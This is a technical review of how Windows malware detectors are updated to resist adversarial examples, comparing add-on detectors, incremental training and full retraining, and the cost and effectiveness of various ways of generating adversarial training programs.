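Let *b*(*x*) be the baseline's score for a file and *e*(*x*) the score from EXE-scanner, with thresholds *s* and *t*. The pair flags the file if

*b*(*x*) ≥ *s* or *e*(*x*) ≥ *t*

EXE-scanner only checks files with *b*(*x*) below *s*, so it can change a harmless verdict to a malicious one but not the reverse. Every malicious file that the baseline caught therefore stays caught, and malware flips cannot occur however badly EXE-scanner performs.

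For the same reason, the add-on can't withdraw a false alarm. Suppose the baseline flags a share *p* of harmless files, and the add-on flags a share *a* of the harmless files that the baseline passes. The pair's FPR is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

which is never lower than *p*. Recall combines in the same way. If the baseline catches 90% of some group of malicious files and the add-on catches 80% of the rest, the pair catches 98%.

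The two detectors together may thus raise at most 242 false alarms at an FPR of 1%, and far fewer at stricter rates. Kozak and colleagues set the baseline's threshold first, then set the add-on's to stay within what remains. If the baseline raises 230 false alarms, for example, the add-on's threshold must be high enough to limit it to 12 more.

If a defender raised *s*, the baseline would produce fewer false alarms and leave more of the allowance to the add-on, but it would also stop catching malware with scores between the old threshold and the new one. Some of those files would become malware flips unless the add-on caught them. The guarantee therefore holds only while the baseline keeps the same trees and threshold. The defender also has to change the add-on's threshold whenever they replace the baseline, because the new baseline will pass a different set of harmless files.

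The add-on examines every file that the baseline passes, which on an ordinary computer is nearly all of them because most files are harmless. With an EMBER-based baseline, this adds little computation because both models can use the same feature vector.

Commercial products already run several detectors in sequence. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as signatures, then static analysis, then dynamic analysis. A signature check takes hundredths of a second and dynamic analysis takes several seconds, so classifying easy files early saves time.

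They built such a system and tried training the later stages only on files that the earlier stages hadn't settled. This reduced the resources needed for training and only slightly worsened ordinary detection, but it made the system more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They attribute the loss to the smaller training sets and to a wider attack surface, since an attacker can try to get an early stage to pass the file confidently. EXE-scanner differs somewhat because Kozak and colleagues left out all unaltered malware on principle, without checking which of it the baseline misses. But the add-on's training data has the same kind of gap, which shows in the results on newer files.

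### Recall on known adversarial examples

The table gives recall on adversarial examples that the same attack tools made from other malware. The fitting times exclude the time spent making the training examples.

| Update | Fitting time | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 24 s | 97.8% | 64.7% |
| Add-on | 290 s | 97.3% | 78.0% |
| Full retraining | 1,374 s | 98.2% | 87.0% |

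At a false positive rate of 1%, the updates perform within a percentage point of one another, so a defender could reasonably choose the fastest. At 0.1%, which is closer to practical use, the incremental model misses 35.3% of the examples, while the fully retrained model misses 13.0%. Full retraining took only 230 seconds longer than fitting the original baseline.

At 0.01%, the order reverses and full retraining no longer performs best. This result is hard to interpret because so few harmless files determine each threshold. In the first version of the paper, Kozak and colleagues suggested that adversarial training may give a few harmless files very high scores because some attacks change only a few header bytes and others insert material from harmless programs. A model that learns to classify the resulting files as malicious may also misclassify harmless programs that resemble them.

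Suppose the retrained model gives three such programs a score of 0.999. At an FPR of 1%, they hardly matter because 242 false alarms are allowed. At 0.01%, only two are allowed, so the threshold has to rise above 0.999, and the model misses every malicious file that scores below it. The model might still rank almost all malware above almost all harmless software. Repeating the measurement with another sample of harmless files would show whether the reversal comes from the model or from a few programs in this test set.

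Setting the threshold on the test files has another drawback, because a defender has to choose a threshold before knowing which files will arrive. The first version of the paper instead set thresholds on a separate validation set. That set had only 575 harmless files, so a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate depended on just five or six of them. On the 5,983 harmless test files, the incremental model then had a false positive rate of 0.97%, while the fully retrained model's was nearly twice as high, at 1.77%.

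Kozak and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor margins of error. The number of test examples makes the results look more precise than they are, because many examples descend from the same program. In the first version, 13,212 adversarial test files came from 1,785 malicious programs, about seven from each. A detector that misses one version of a program will probably miss others too. If each program counts only once, a recall of 98% has a margin of error of about 0.65 points, which is about as large as the differences at an FPR of 1%. The differences at 0.1% are 9 to 22 points, too large for this margin to explain, but the threshold there depends on only 24 harmless files.

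The type of alteration also matters. The first version reports, for each attack, how often the attacked model backed by EXE-scanner caught examples built against that model alone. Together, the two detectors caught 93.5% of examples from an attack that changed 58 header bytes on average, 94.0% from one that changed 117, and at least 97% from every attack that changed more. This is consistent with EXE-scanner's reliance on file size and section counts, which small edits hardly change.

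### A difference in data as well as method

The incremental model's low recall at 0.1% may not be due to incremental training alone, because the incremental update and full retraining also used different data. Full retraining included the old malware, while the incremental update used EXE-scanner's training set, which contains no unaltered malware.

EXE-scanner can train without unaltered malware because the baseline detector runs first, but the incremental model has no detector in front of it. Its new trees learned from a set in which attack tools had produced every malicious file. Traces of those tools are enough to separate such files from harmless ones, so the new trees had little need for features that mark the malicious code itself. At a strict threshold, traces are poor evidence, because some harmless programs have them too. The fully retrained model's trees also had to classify unaltered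 malware, which kept the other features in use. Kozak and colleagues similarly suggest that the incremental model may miss correlations with the ordinary files.

Another explanation is that the incremental model keeps its old trees, and the new ones didn't fully outweigh them. Both effects could contribute, and the experiment can't separate them.

Repeating the incremental update with some old malware in its batch would largely settle whether its weakness comes from the batch or from the old trees. The update took 24 seconds with 219,411 files, so adding 100,000 old malicious files would probably keep it under a minute. If recall at 0.1% then rose close to 87%, the weakness came from the batch, and defenders could keep the fast update by storing a sample of old malware. If recall stayed near 65%, the old trees would be the likelier cause, and only refitting would remove them.

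Grosse and colleagues had also mixed their adversarial examples with harmless apps only, so neither experiment shows how well incremental training works when the defender also mixes in ordinary malware.

### How many verdicts changed for the worse

The first version of the paper counts flips on 5,983 harmless and 14,997 malicious test files, with thresholds meant to give a false positive rate of 1%.

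| Model | FPR reached | Recall on adversarial examples | Malware flips | Goodware flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.05% | 94.8% | n/a | n/a |
| Incremental | 0.97% | 98.6% | 13 | 5 |
| Add-on | 1.10% | 99.4% | 0 | 3 |
| Full retraining | 1.77% | 99.5% | 27 | 73 |

Kozak and colleagues regard the 73 goodware flips as the more alarming result, but the number partly depends on the threshold. The baseline's FPR amounts to about 63 false alarms and the fully retrained model's to about 106, so retraining added 73 false alarms and removed about 30. A higher threshold that brought the total back to 63 would have reduced the goodware flips, but it would probably have raised the malware flips above 27, because some malware would have scored below it.

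The incremental model's total number of false alarms fell from about 63 to 58, with 5 new ones and about 10 that disappeared. The add-on's total rose from about 63 to 66. The three extra alarms are its three goodware flips, which follows from the decision rule.

The malware flips are few compared with the gains in detection. After subtracting the flips, full retraining detected about 710 more malicious files than the baseline, the add-on about 670 more and the incremental update about 550 more. Most of these were adversarial examples, which made up 88% of the malicious test files. If most of the malware were ordinary, the gains would be smaller, but the number of flips might not fall.

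All three updates also improved detection of the unaltered malware in the test set. The published rates imply that the baseline caught about 93% of it, the incremental model and the add-on about 96%, and the fully retrained model about 98%. The fully retrained model's higher FPR contributed to its result. The gains from the incremental model and the add-on are surprising because neither trained on unaltered malware during the update. They probably improved because the adversarial examples still contain the malware they were made from, which came from the same online repository as the test malware.

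A defender can reverse flips on known files without changing the model. Ponte and colleagues point out that products often keep blocklists of known malicious byte patterns and allowlists of known harmless files. Before releasing a retrained model, the defender could run the old and new models on the stored collection and add every flipped file to the appropriate list. This wouldn't help with files outside the collection. Flips in a test set are useful mainly for estimating how many of those files will flip.

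The counts lack a control, such as the number of flips after refitting the baseline on its old data with a different random seed. Without one, it is impossible to tell how many of the 27 and 73 flips come from the adversarial examples and how many from refitting itself.

Updates can cause flips in robustness as well as accuracy, so the new model may miss an altered file that the old one caught. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) demonstrates this for image classifiers and reduces it by constraining the fine-tuning. With an added detector, the decision rule prevents this kind of flip too, because the two detectors together catch every altered file that the baseline caught alone.

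### Malware from 2022 on

Kozak and colleagues tested the models on newer files, using the thresholds that had given an FPR of 1% on the older ones. Recall was 77.9% for the incremental model, 69.7% for the add-on, 69.6% for the baseline and 51.8% for full retraining. The fully retrained model had done best on known adversarial examples at an FPR of 0.1%, but its recall here was about 18 points below the baseline's.

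The add-on, EXE-scanner, gained only a tenth of a point over the baseline. It learned to recognise files that attack tools have altered, but most new malware presumably evades the baseline simply by being new. An add-on of this kind doesn't slow the baseline's ageing, so the defender still has to update the baseline for ordinary drift.

The result for full retraining has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. The model may have become worse at telling new malware from new harmless software, or it may still rank them well but have an old threshold that is now too high. If training on adversarial examples raised the scores of some older harmless programs, the threshold had to rise to keep the FPR at 1%. New malware scoring 0.9 would then be missed at a threshold of 0.95, even if hardly any new harmless file scored above 0.5.

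Recall alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations, because at a fixed threshold, each model has a different FPR on the newer files. For example, a hypothetical detector that catches 52% of new malware and flags 0.2% of new harmless files may be better than one that catches 78% and flags 3%. Part of the incremental model's lead could likewise come from flagging more files overall, including harmless ones.

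Resetting every threshold on harmless files from 2022 onward and measuring recall again would separate the two effects. It would also be closer to what a careful defender does. Any part of the fall in recall that comes from the threshold would need little work to repair, because recent harmless software is easy to collect and moving a threshold takes no training. A loss in ranking would require another update with new malware.

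The test is also limited evidence about updating, because no model had trained on files from 2022 or later. A defender who retrained from scratch in 2024 would include labelled malware from 2022 and 2023, which is a main reason for retraining. The 51.8% is evidence against adding a large set of adversarial examples to old data and then leaving the threshold unchanged for years. It doesn't show that full retraining on current data would perform worse than an incremental update on current data.

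### Pairing the add-on with commercial engines

An added detector needs only the first detector's verdict, so it can run after a product whose model and training data are secret. Only the vendor can retrain such a product, whether fully or incrementally. Kozak and colleagues tested an added detector with ten commercial antivirus engines on VirusTotal, and kept the engines anonymous to comply with VirusTotal's rules.

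In the first version of the paper, the engines alone caught between 72.9% and 97.0% of the adversarial examples. With EXE-scanner behind them, all ten caught between 98.8% and 99.6%. EXE-scanner added 11 or 12 false alarms per engine on the 5,983 harmless files, or about 0.2%. The paper describes this increase as minimal, and the combined false positive rate stayed below 1% in every case.

By a vendor's standards, the increase is large. The lowest FPR among the ten engines was 0.05%, or three false alarms, and the add-on raised that to 15. On a million harmless files, an extra 0.2% means about 2,000 more false alarms. If the same stream contained 100 adversarial examples that the engine would have missed, the add-on would catch nearly all of them but raise twenty times as many false alarms. The add-on's value therefore depends on how common such files are, which a vendor can't learn from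 a test set where adversarial examples outnumber harmless files two to one.

Kozak and colleagues also used the engines to choose the test files. They checked the unaltered malware against ten commercial engines and removed harmless files that leading engines flagged as suspicious. This is a reasonable way to clean up labels, but it also removes files on which the engines would have raised false alarms. The engines' measured FPRs are therefore probably too low, which makes the add-on's false alarms look worse by comparison.

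The revised version gives identical results for the ten engines in two tables, one labelled as an FPR of 0.01% and the other as 0.1%. One of the labels is presumably wrong, so the revised engine results don't show how the add-on behaves at either rate. As with the baseline, the examples were transfer attacks, and the attacker didn't try to evade the engine and the add-on together.

### Attacks on the updated detector

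Kozak and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against detectors with EXE-scanner attached. In the revised version, these systems detected between 87% and 99% of the new examples from some attack tools, but only 18% and 39% of those from two others.

The low figures matter more than the average, because an attacker can try several tools and keep whichever works. They are also much lower than in the first version, which used 500 malicious programs and five attack configurations. In that version, the pair's two worst detection rates were 63.0% and 74.4%, against attacks that targeted the pair. It had caught 99.0% and 97.0% of the examples that the same two attacks built against the first detector alone. For the other three attacks, detection was between 4 and 10 points lower when they targeted the pair.

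A defender who tested only with the old examples would therefore have seen almost no difference between attacks that the pair withstands and attacks that defeat it. EXE-scanner had learned the traces from files that were not made to evade it. Once the attack tool used EXE-scanner's verdict in its search, it kept only files that EXE-scanner also classified as benign.

The pair still did better than the first detector alone. MalConv alone detected 6.0% of the examples from the most successful attack in the first version, while the pair detected 63.0%. But the attacks could have been stronger. Kozak and colleagues used the same settings as before and didn't increase the budget for the harder target. One of the five attacks followed a strategy that its developers had trained against a different boosted-tree model, and another chose its changes at random. An attacker who retrained the strategy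 against the pair or ran the tools for longer would probably evade it more often.

Only systems with the add-on were attacked, so it is unknown how the fully retrained and incremental models would have fared against the same tools. The 18% therefore doesn't show that an add-on is easier to defeat than a retrained detector. The fully retrained model was trained on the same adversarial examples and could have learned the same traces. Full retraining could also refit the trees that the attackers were exploiting, which might have made evasion harder.

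Other experiments give only rough guidance. The adversarially trained trees of Gimenez and colleagues resisted most new attacks, but only short ones. In 2016, Grosse and colleagues ran new attacks on their incrementally trained networks, and in the results they describe, at least two-thirds of the previously detected malware still evaded detection. Their update was very small, a single round of 20 to 250 examples, and their detector, features and attack differ too much from those of Kozak and colleagues to rank the methods. A usable comparison would run the same attack tools, with the same time limit, against fully retrained, incrementally trained and added-detector versions of one baseline.

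## What it costs to make adversarial training data

Full retraining and incremental training both need adversarial examples, and making these can take far longer than fitting the model. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack tool that took 45.3 seconds on average to produce one working altered program. At that speed, the 1,350 seconds of fitting time that Kozak and colleagues saved by updating incrementally would be enough to make about 30 examples, while the 119,411 in their training set would take about 63 days of computation. Kozak and colleagues' tools probably ran at other speeds, since some change only a few header bytes, but even at one second per example, generation would take 33 hours.

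### Why working programs are slow to make

Following the gradient of the detector's loss is a quick way to alter a feature vector. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), at 0.002 seconds per vector. AIMED, the tool they used to alter real programs, was about 22,650 times slower. It edits a malicious file, runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works, computes its features and runs the detector on them. It then combines and edits the more promising candidates and repeats the process. Every candidate has to be run, including those that crash and those that the detector still catches.

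Labor adds to the cost. Someone has to design edits that keep a program working and set up the isolated environment so that the malware can't damage the defender's own systems. Standard software libraries already include PGD, so no one has to write it.

A long run may also produce very little. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) applied eleven attack techniques against MalConv, using 285 malicious programs, five from each of 57 families. The attacks produced 4,336 evading versions, but a single technique accounted for 2,443 of them. Two others failed on at least 98% of the programs. Running all eleven took about 655 minutes per family, not including checks that the altered files still worked. Rullo capped each attack at 15 or 80 steps, so longer runs would probably have found more.

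Generating adversarial examples also takes longer as the update proceeds, because the detector becomes more robust and harder to fool.

### Scaling up for a raw-byte detector

In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained MalConv on working adversarial examples on a scale that had previously been impractical. They used 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020, and three kinds of attack:

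- The instruction attack replaces or reorders instructions without changing what the program does.
- The displacement attack moves blocks of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- The appending attack adds bytes at the end of the file.

All three use the detector's own gradient to choose their changes, so they assume an attacker who knows the whole model.

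In earlier work, the instruction attack took 4,424 seconds per file. At that rate, making the 220,000 adversarial examples needed for one pass over the training data would take about 31 years if they were made one at a time. Lucas and colleagues reduced this time in three ways. They limited attacks to ten passes through each program, down from 200, because the first few passes have most of the effect. They fixed slow code, which cut the time per file from 2,116 to 132 seconds for the instruction attack and from 233 to 63 seconds for the displacement attack, measured with a cap of five passes. Finally, they ran more than 140 copies of the attack software in parallel on thirteen servers. A full pass over the training data then took one to ten days.

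They also prepared 126,009 programs to alter, whereas earlier work used 200. Making many altered versions of a few programs would have taken less effort, but the detector could then have memorised the parts that no attack changes. With the larger collection, they also found a fault in the older attack code that could break some of the programs it altered.

Training started from an existing MalConv model. Each batch of eight files contained four ordinary files and four adversarial examples, some of them harmless programs altered to look malicious. The 55,000 batches contained 220,000 ordinary files, nearly as many as the 222,653 in the training set, so this fine-tuning was not incremental training.

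Lucas and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks on each updated model, using 100 malicious programs that it hadn't trained on. They allowed up to 200 passes per program and set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. In the best case, training on displacement examples reduced the displacement attack's success from 90% to 5%. The instruction attack's success fell at best from 26% to 6%, and the appending attack's from 84% to 30%.

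In each of these cases, the model had trained on the same kind of attack it then faced. Protection against other kinds was much weaker. After training on ten-pass instruction examples, the displacement attack still succeeded 82% of the time, and the appending attack's success rose slightly, from 84% to 89%. Training on all three kinds together gave more even protection, with attack success rates of 14% for displacement, 13% for instructions and 21% for appending, but recall on ordinary malware fell from 96.1% to 91.2%. Lucas and colleagues also attacked this model with a separate set of tools that rename or add sections, among other changes. It caught 49% of those files, compared with 23% for the original model.

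### How much effort each example needs

The training examples didn't have to be as strong as the attacks they protected against. This table shows how often the full displacement attack, with up to 200 passes, succeeded after training on weaker versions of it. Without such training, it succeeded 90% of the time.

| Passes per training example | Time per example | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|
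| 1 | 28 s | 30% |
| 3 | 45 s | 16% |
| 5 | 63 s | 13% |
| 10 | 101 s | 9% |

The last figure is higher than the best case of 5%, apparently because it averages over several versions of the model. Going from one pass to three adds 17 seconds per example and nearly halves the attack's success rate. Going from five to ten adds 38 seconds and lowers the rate by four points, which may be partly chance with only 100 test programs.

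After 10,000 batches of training, the displacement attack's success rate had already fallen to 21%, and another 45,000 batches only lowered it to 14%. But recall on ordinary malware had dropped to 89.8% after the first 10,000 batches, and it took the rest of the training to recover to 94.8%. The defender therefore made 180,000 more adversarial examples in a stage that mainly improved recall on unaltered malware.

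Every batch contained both ordinary and adversarial files, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary files alone would have restored the recall. If so, a defender could stop making adversarial examples after the first 40,000 and save about 80% of the generation cost. The model might then forget the adversarial examples, but the defender could limit this by reusing some of those already made.

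Programs can also be altered at random, without consulting the detector. The altered files still work, but training on them gave little protection and saved hardly any time. Random displacement only reduced the attack's success to 78%, compared with 13% for examples that followed the gradient, and random instruction changes gave no protection. Following the gradient made displacement and appending examples at most 20% slower to produce, and it made instruction examples almost four times faster.

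Training on files with data appended equal to 1% of their size protected against additions of up to 5%. But when Lucas and colleagues also trained on the larger additions, recall on ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%, and all three attacks became more successful.

### Training on files that don't run

Much of the effort goes into keeping the altered program working, and Lucas and colleagues suspected that a defender could skip this step. The displacement and appending examples both contain bytes chosen for their strong effect on the detector's score. If the detector mainly needs to learn not to rely on such bytes, it doesn't matter whether the file runs.

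Greedy-training finds the bytes that most influence the detector's verdict, up to 1% of the file, and replaces them with values that push the verdict the wrong way, which usually breaks the file. Training on such files reduced the displacement attack's success rate from 90% to 67%, the appending attack's from 84% to 54% and the instruction attack's from 26% to 22%. This modest protection came with a drop in recall on ordinary malware from 96% to 86%.

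In 2024, Lucas, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, published an improved version, GreedyBlock-training. It differs from Greedy-training in four respects:

- The altered bytes form between one and five continuous blocks instead of being scattered through the file. This looks more like what the displacement and appending attacks do.
- Training randomly blanks out part of the network's input and part of a later layer, a technique called dropout, so that the model can't depend on a few bytes.
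- Only one file in each batch is altered, instead of half of them, which leaves more ordinary files to keep recall up.
- Training lasts for up to three passes over the data, and some models use smaller alterations.

The table compares the most robust model from each method. The second column shows the success of the most effective attack against that model, out of seven variants of the same three attacks.

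| Training examples | Most successful attack | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Estimated computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99% | 96% | n/a |
| Instruction | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Displacement | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending | 80% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Greedy | 79% | 76% | 2 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

GreedyBlock-training did better than training on all three real attacks in every column, and it took about a sixteenth of the computation. The Greedy-training row is a little unfair because its numbers match the 2023 model after only 10,000 batches. After 55,000 batches, that model's recall was 86%.

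The word "hours" in the paper's title also understates the time, since the best model took about 258 hours of elapsed time on a single server. The 173 days are the combined time of many processes, and the same work spread over 140 processes takes about 30 hours. A defender with a large cluster might therefore finish sooner with real adversarial examples, while one with a single server could hardly use them.

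The best GreedyBlock model was one of 375 that Lucas and colleagues trained with different settings. They chose it by its results on the same 100 malicious programs used for the figures in the table, so its success on new programs is likely to be somewhat lower. All the attacks used the network's gradient, as the training did, so the result may not hold for attackers who copy material from harmless programs without access to the model. Both studies used files from 2020 and a detector design from 2017, and current detectors may respond differently.

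### Choosing among many trained detectors

Researchers need adversarial examples for testing as well as training. With up to 200 passes, the instruction attack took 908 seconds per example and the displacement attack took 487 seconds. Attacking all 375 models took several months, far longer than training the best one.

Lucas and colleagues looked for faster measurements, which they call robustness proxies, to predict how well a model resists the slow attacks. One group measures how sharply the model's score depends on individual bytes, since earlier work on images had found smoother dependence in robust models. Another proxy is the success of the appending attack, which takes only about five seconds per file. The rest come from the model's results on ordinary test files, such as its recall. They combine these measurements into a prediction using a linear regression fitted to models that have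 already been tested against the slow attacks.

In one trial, researchers first dropped every model with a recall below 80%, which left 246. They attacked 49 of these, chosen at random, to fit a regression that predicts robustness. They then ranked the other 197 by predicted robustness and attacked only the top tenth. In total they attacked 69 models instead of 375, and they almost always found the most robust one. Across their trials, they estimate that using proxies for robustness let them find the most robust detector with about 20% to 50% of the computation.

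The proxies separate good models from bad ones much better than they separate the best from the nearly best. In this trial, predicted and measured robustness had a correlation of 0.91 across all the models not used to fit the regression. In another trial, which discarded the weaker half of the candidates after each pass over the data, the correlation among the last 12 models was only 0.06. A defender would therefore still have to run the real attacks on a shortlist of models. The regression is also fitted to particular attacks, so a new kind of attack would require refitting it.

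### When unrealistic examples fail

Dyrmishi and colleagues had reached a much less encouraging result in 2022. Their detector, a random forest, averaged the votes of many decision trees and used 24,222 features computed from Windows programs. They retrained it in full on the original data plus 1,500 adversarial examples from one of several sources, then measured its accuracy on malware altered by AIMED.

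| Examples added | Time per example | Accuracy on AIMED's files |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 76.3% |
| Vectors from PGD | 0.002 s | 76.8% |
| Vectors that obey rules of the file format | 36 s | 75.8% |
| Working programs from AIMED | 45.3 s | 95.2% |

The gain from PGD is about six of the 1,069 test files. Increasing the number of vectors from 1,500 to 6,000 didn't help either. The third row is perhaps the most discouraging, because those vectors took almost as long to make as real programs. They satisfied every rule Dyrmishi and colleagues wrote down, such as keeping the total number of imports consistent with the individual import features. But a vector that satisfies these rules may not correspond to any program, and satisfying them didn't make the vectors useful for training.

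Training on working adversarial programs raised accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy on ordinary files rose slightly too. At AIMED's average speed, making 1,500 of these programs takes about 19 hours. Many defenders can spare that much time, and 1,500 is far fewer than the 40,000 examples MalConv was trained on in its first 10,000 batches. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of this gap is due to the type of model.

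This need not contradict the finding that broken files can harden MalConv, because the two kinds of unrealistic example have different faults. A file altered by Greedy-training doesn't run, but it is still a sequence of bytes, which is all MalConv reads. It also resembles the real attacks in that study, which insert influential bytes chosen with the same kind of gradient. The PGD vectors were very unlike AIMED's files. PGD changed almost every feature slightly, while AIMED made large changes, mostly to features for imported functions and byte frequencies.

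Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which AIMED and PGD moved a file's features. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average was 0.39. They also divided the distance each attack moved a file by the distance to the nearest harmless file. This ratio averaged 42 for AIMED and 0.02 for PGD.

The same paper includes a case where unrealistic examples worked as well as realistic ones. Training a detector of traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) on PGD vectors raised its accuracy against a realistic attack from 0% to 100% on one dataset, as did training on the realistic attack. None of the PGD vectors obeyed the rules of network traffic, but both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port, and moved the data in nearly the same direction.

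So an example can be useful without being a working program if it changes the detector's input as a real attack would. A working program isn't necessarily a useful example, since the random alterations of Lucas and colleagues left programs working but taught the detector little. Grouping the altered bytes into blocks brought Greedy-training closer to the real attacks, which fits this explanation, although the other three changes may have contributed as much.

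The PGD vectors may also have failed partly because they were computed on a different model from the one they were used to retrain. A random forest has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the vectors on a separate neural network, then retrained the forest on them once. Greedy-training computes its alterations on the model being trained and keeps adjusting them as the model changes.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will, whatever the budget. Three applications are weak evidence for "never", but the advice is easy to follow. A defender can train on a small batch of easily made unrealistic examples, test the detector on a few hundred working adversarial programs, and give up on the method if accuracy hasn't improved.

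### Searching only among possible changes

A defender can make the search for realistic examples more efficient instead of making easily generated examples more realistic. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a goal. They hardened a machine-learning component of a commercial antivirus product. It detects malware from text reports of what a program did in an isolated environment, such as the files it opened and the system functions it called.

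The AutoRobust method begins with a list of changes an attacker could make to a program without affecting its function. At each step, the learner receives the current version and selects a change from the list, continuing until the altered version fools the detector. The method never has to convert an altered vector back into a program, because every step corresponds to something a real program could do. The defender then trains the detector on the altered reports.

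After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also argue that the method can support a guarantee against a well-defined set of changes. Both the result and the guarantee apply only to changes in that set. They therefore recommend training on the full range of attacks that are possible in practice, and possibly only on those. The 2023 results for MalConv give some support to covering the full range, since training on the instruction attack alone made the appending attack slightly more successful.

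### Training on internal representations

Phantomware, which Rullo published in October 2026, doesn't alter files at all. It makes up new sets of the 128 numbers that MalConv's last layer turns into a score. It is meant for the first days of a malware campaign, when the defender may have only a handful of specimens. It works as follows:

1. Select harmless files whose 128 numbers are either close to those of the new malware family or at the outer edge of the harmless range.
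2. Calculate the average difference between the family's numbers and those of the selected harmless files, giving more weight to the numbers that separate the two groups best.
3. Add a random fraction of this difference, between a tenth and the whole, to a harmless file's numbers, and label the result malicious.
4. Train only the last layer on these synthetic examples together with a small sample of real files.

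Rullo used 50 synthetic examples and 2,000 real files per family, so the training was incremental. Generating the examples took about six minutes, nearly all spent selecting the harmless files, while the eleven attacks took 655 minutes.

To test the method, Rullo trained MalConv with only five specimens of one family at a time and ran it on that family's ten most recent files. Over 57 families, the original model caught 510 of 570 files. It missed at least one file in 23 families, and after Rullo updated it for those families, it caught 558 files in total, or 98%. Making ten times as many synthetic examples did not improve detection further.

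The false positive rate rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Rullo didn't compare the models at the same false positive rate, so part of the gain in recall may come from the detector flagging more samples overall, both malicious and benign.

Fine-tuning the last layer on files from the eleven attacks had a similar drawback. It matched Phantomware's recall on all but five of the 23 families, and its false positive rate exceeded 10% for three of them. The number of attack files mattered less than their variety. For one family, the updated model caught all ten test files after training on five examples from one attack, but only four after training on 49 examples from another.

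The 98% was measured on later variants from the same families, which nobody had altered to fool this model, so it isn't evidence of resistance to deliberate evasion. Rullo also tested Phantomware on adversarially generated malware and reports that it is robust there too. But Phantomware updates only the last layer, so it can't separate a malicious file from a harmless one when both are represented by the same 128 numbers.

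## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) alternately retrained a detector and their attack tool, MalGAN, for ten rounds. Each time, the retrained detector caught every known adversarial example until MalGAN was retrained and evaded it completely. Later studies also let the attacker respond to each update, and in most of them the detector eventually gained a clear advantage. These studies differ in what they do with the old model and examples at each update, and in how hard the simulated attacker tries before the experiment ends.

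### Anticipating the reply

A defender who retrains on the latest adversarial examples chooses the best model against an attack that has already happened. A more careful defender would choose a model by how well it does after the attacker has replied to it. This is a two-level optimization problem:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of *L*(*θ*; *r*(*θ*, *x*), *y*)

Here *r*(*θ*, *x*) is the version of program *x* that the attacker would choose against the model *θ*, out of all versions that still work. Finding it is the lower-level problem. The upper-level problem is to choose *θ*, given that the attacker's choice depends on *θ*. If the attacker wants to maximize the defender's loss, this is the single-round min-max objective with working programs instead of altered vectors. The two-level form also allows for attackers with other aims, such as making few changes.

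Suppose an attacker can make one of two alterations, and a defender can choose from three models. The table gives the number of errors each model makes.

| Model | Malware missed under alteration 1 | Malware missed under alteration 2 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 15 |

If the defender uses A, the attacker makes alteration 2. B makes the fewest errors against that alteration, so a defender who trains only on the latest examples switches to B. The attacker then goes back to alteration 1, the defender goes back to A, and the cycle repeats. A defender who anticipates the attacker's reply picks C, which makes at most 25 errors, compared with 95 for A or B.

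The defender can also arrive at C without anticipating attacks, by keeping old examples in the training set. On a training set with both alterations, A and B each make 95 errors and C makes 35. Most of the experiments below therefore accumulate adversarial examples, as in the loop that Li, Vorobeychik and Chen analysed in 2016. Accumulating examples only works if a model like C exists, and the defender may have to accept more false alarms to get one.

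### Three malware families

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, approximated the two-level problem for Windows malware as follows:

1. Fit a random forest to ordinary malicious and harmless files, using EMBER features.
2. Run an attack tool called MAB-malware on the malicious training files, and keep every altered version that evades the current model.
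3. Fit a forest to the original training data plus all the adversarial examples found so far.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the attack finds nothing new.

MAB-malware tries changes such as added sections, appended data and edited header fields, learns which tend to evade the detector, and then removes those that weren't needed. One-shot adversarial training stops after the first pass through step 3.

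The researchers ran the experiment separately for three malware families, which they chose because the attack had worked well on them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on malicious test files against each finished model.

| Family | No adversarial training | One-shot | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

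One round of attack and retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. Accuracy on ordinary files didn't fall, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

These experiments were small, with a total of 250 malicious and 250 harmless files for each family. The percentages imply test sets of about 50 malicious files (1.9% is one file out of 53). With about as many harmless test files, a single false alarm means a false positive rate of about 2%, so the study can't show how the detectors would do at rates of 1% or 0.1%. Each detector also had to recognize only one family, which is much easier than a real product's task.

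The number of new adversarial examples per round shows how differently the three contests went.

| Family | New examples in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 130, 139, 5, 4 | 278 |
| Strab | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 | 371 |
| DCRat | 155, 155, 155 | 465 |

For DCRat, the attack produced a full batch of 155 examples three times in a row and then stopped working. After the first two updates, a defender would have seen no progress and might well have given up one round too early.

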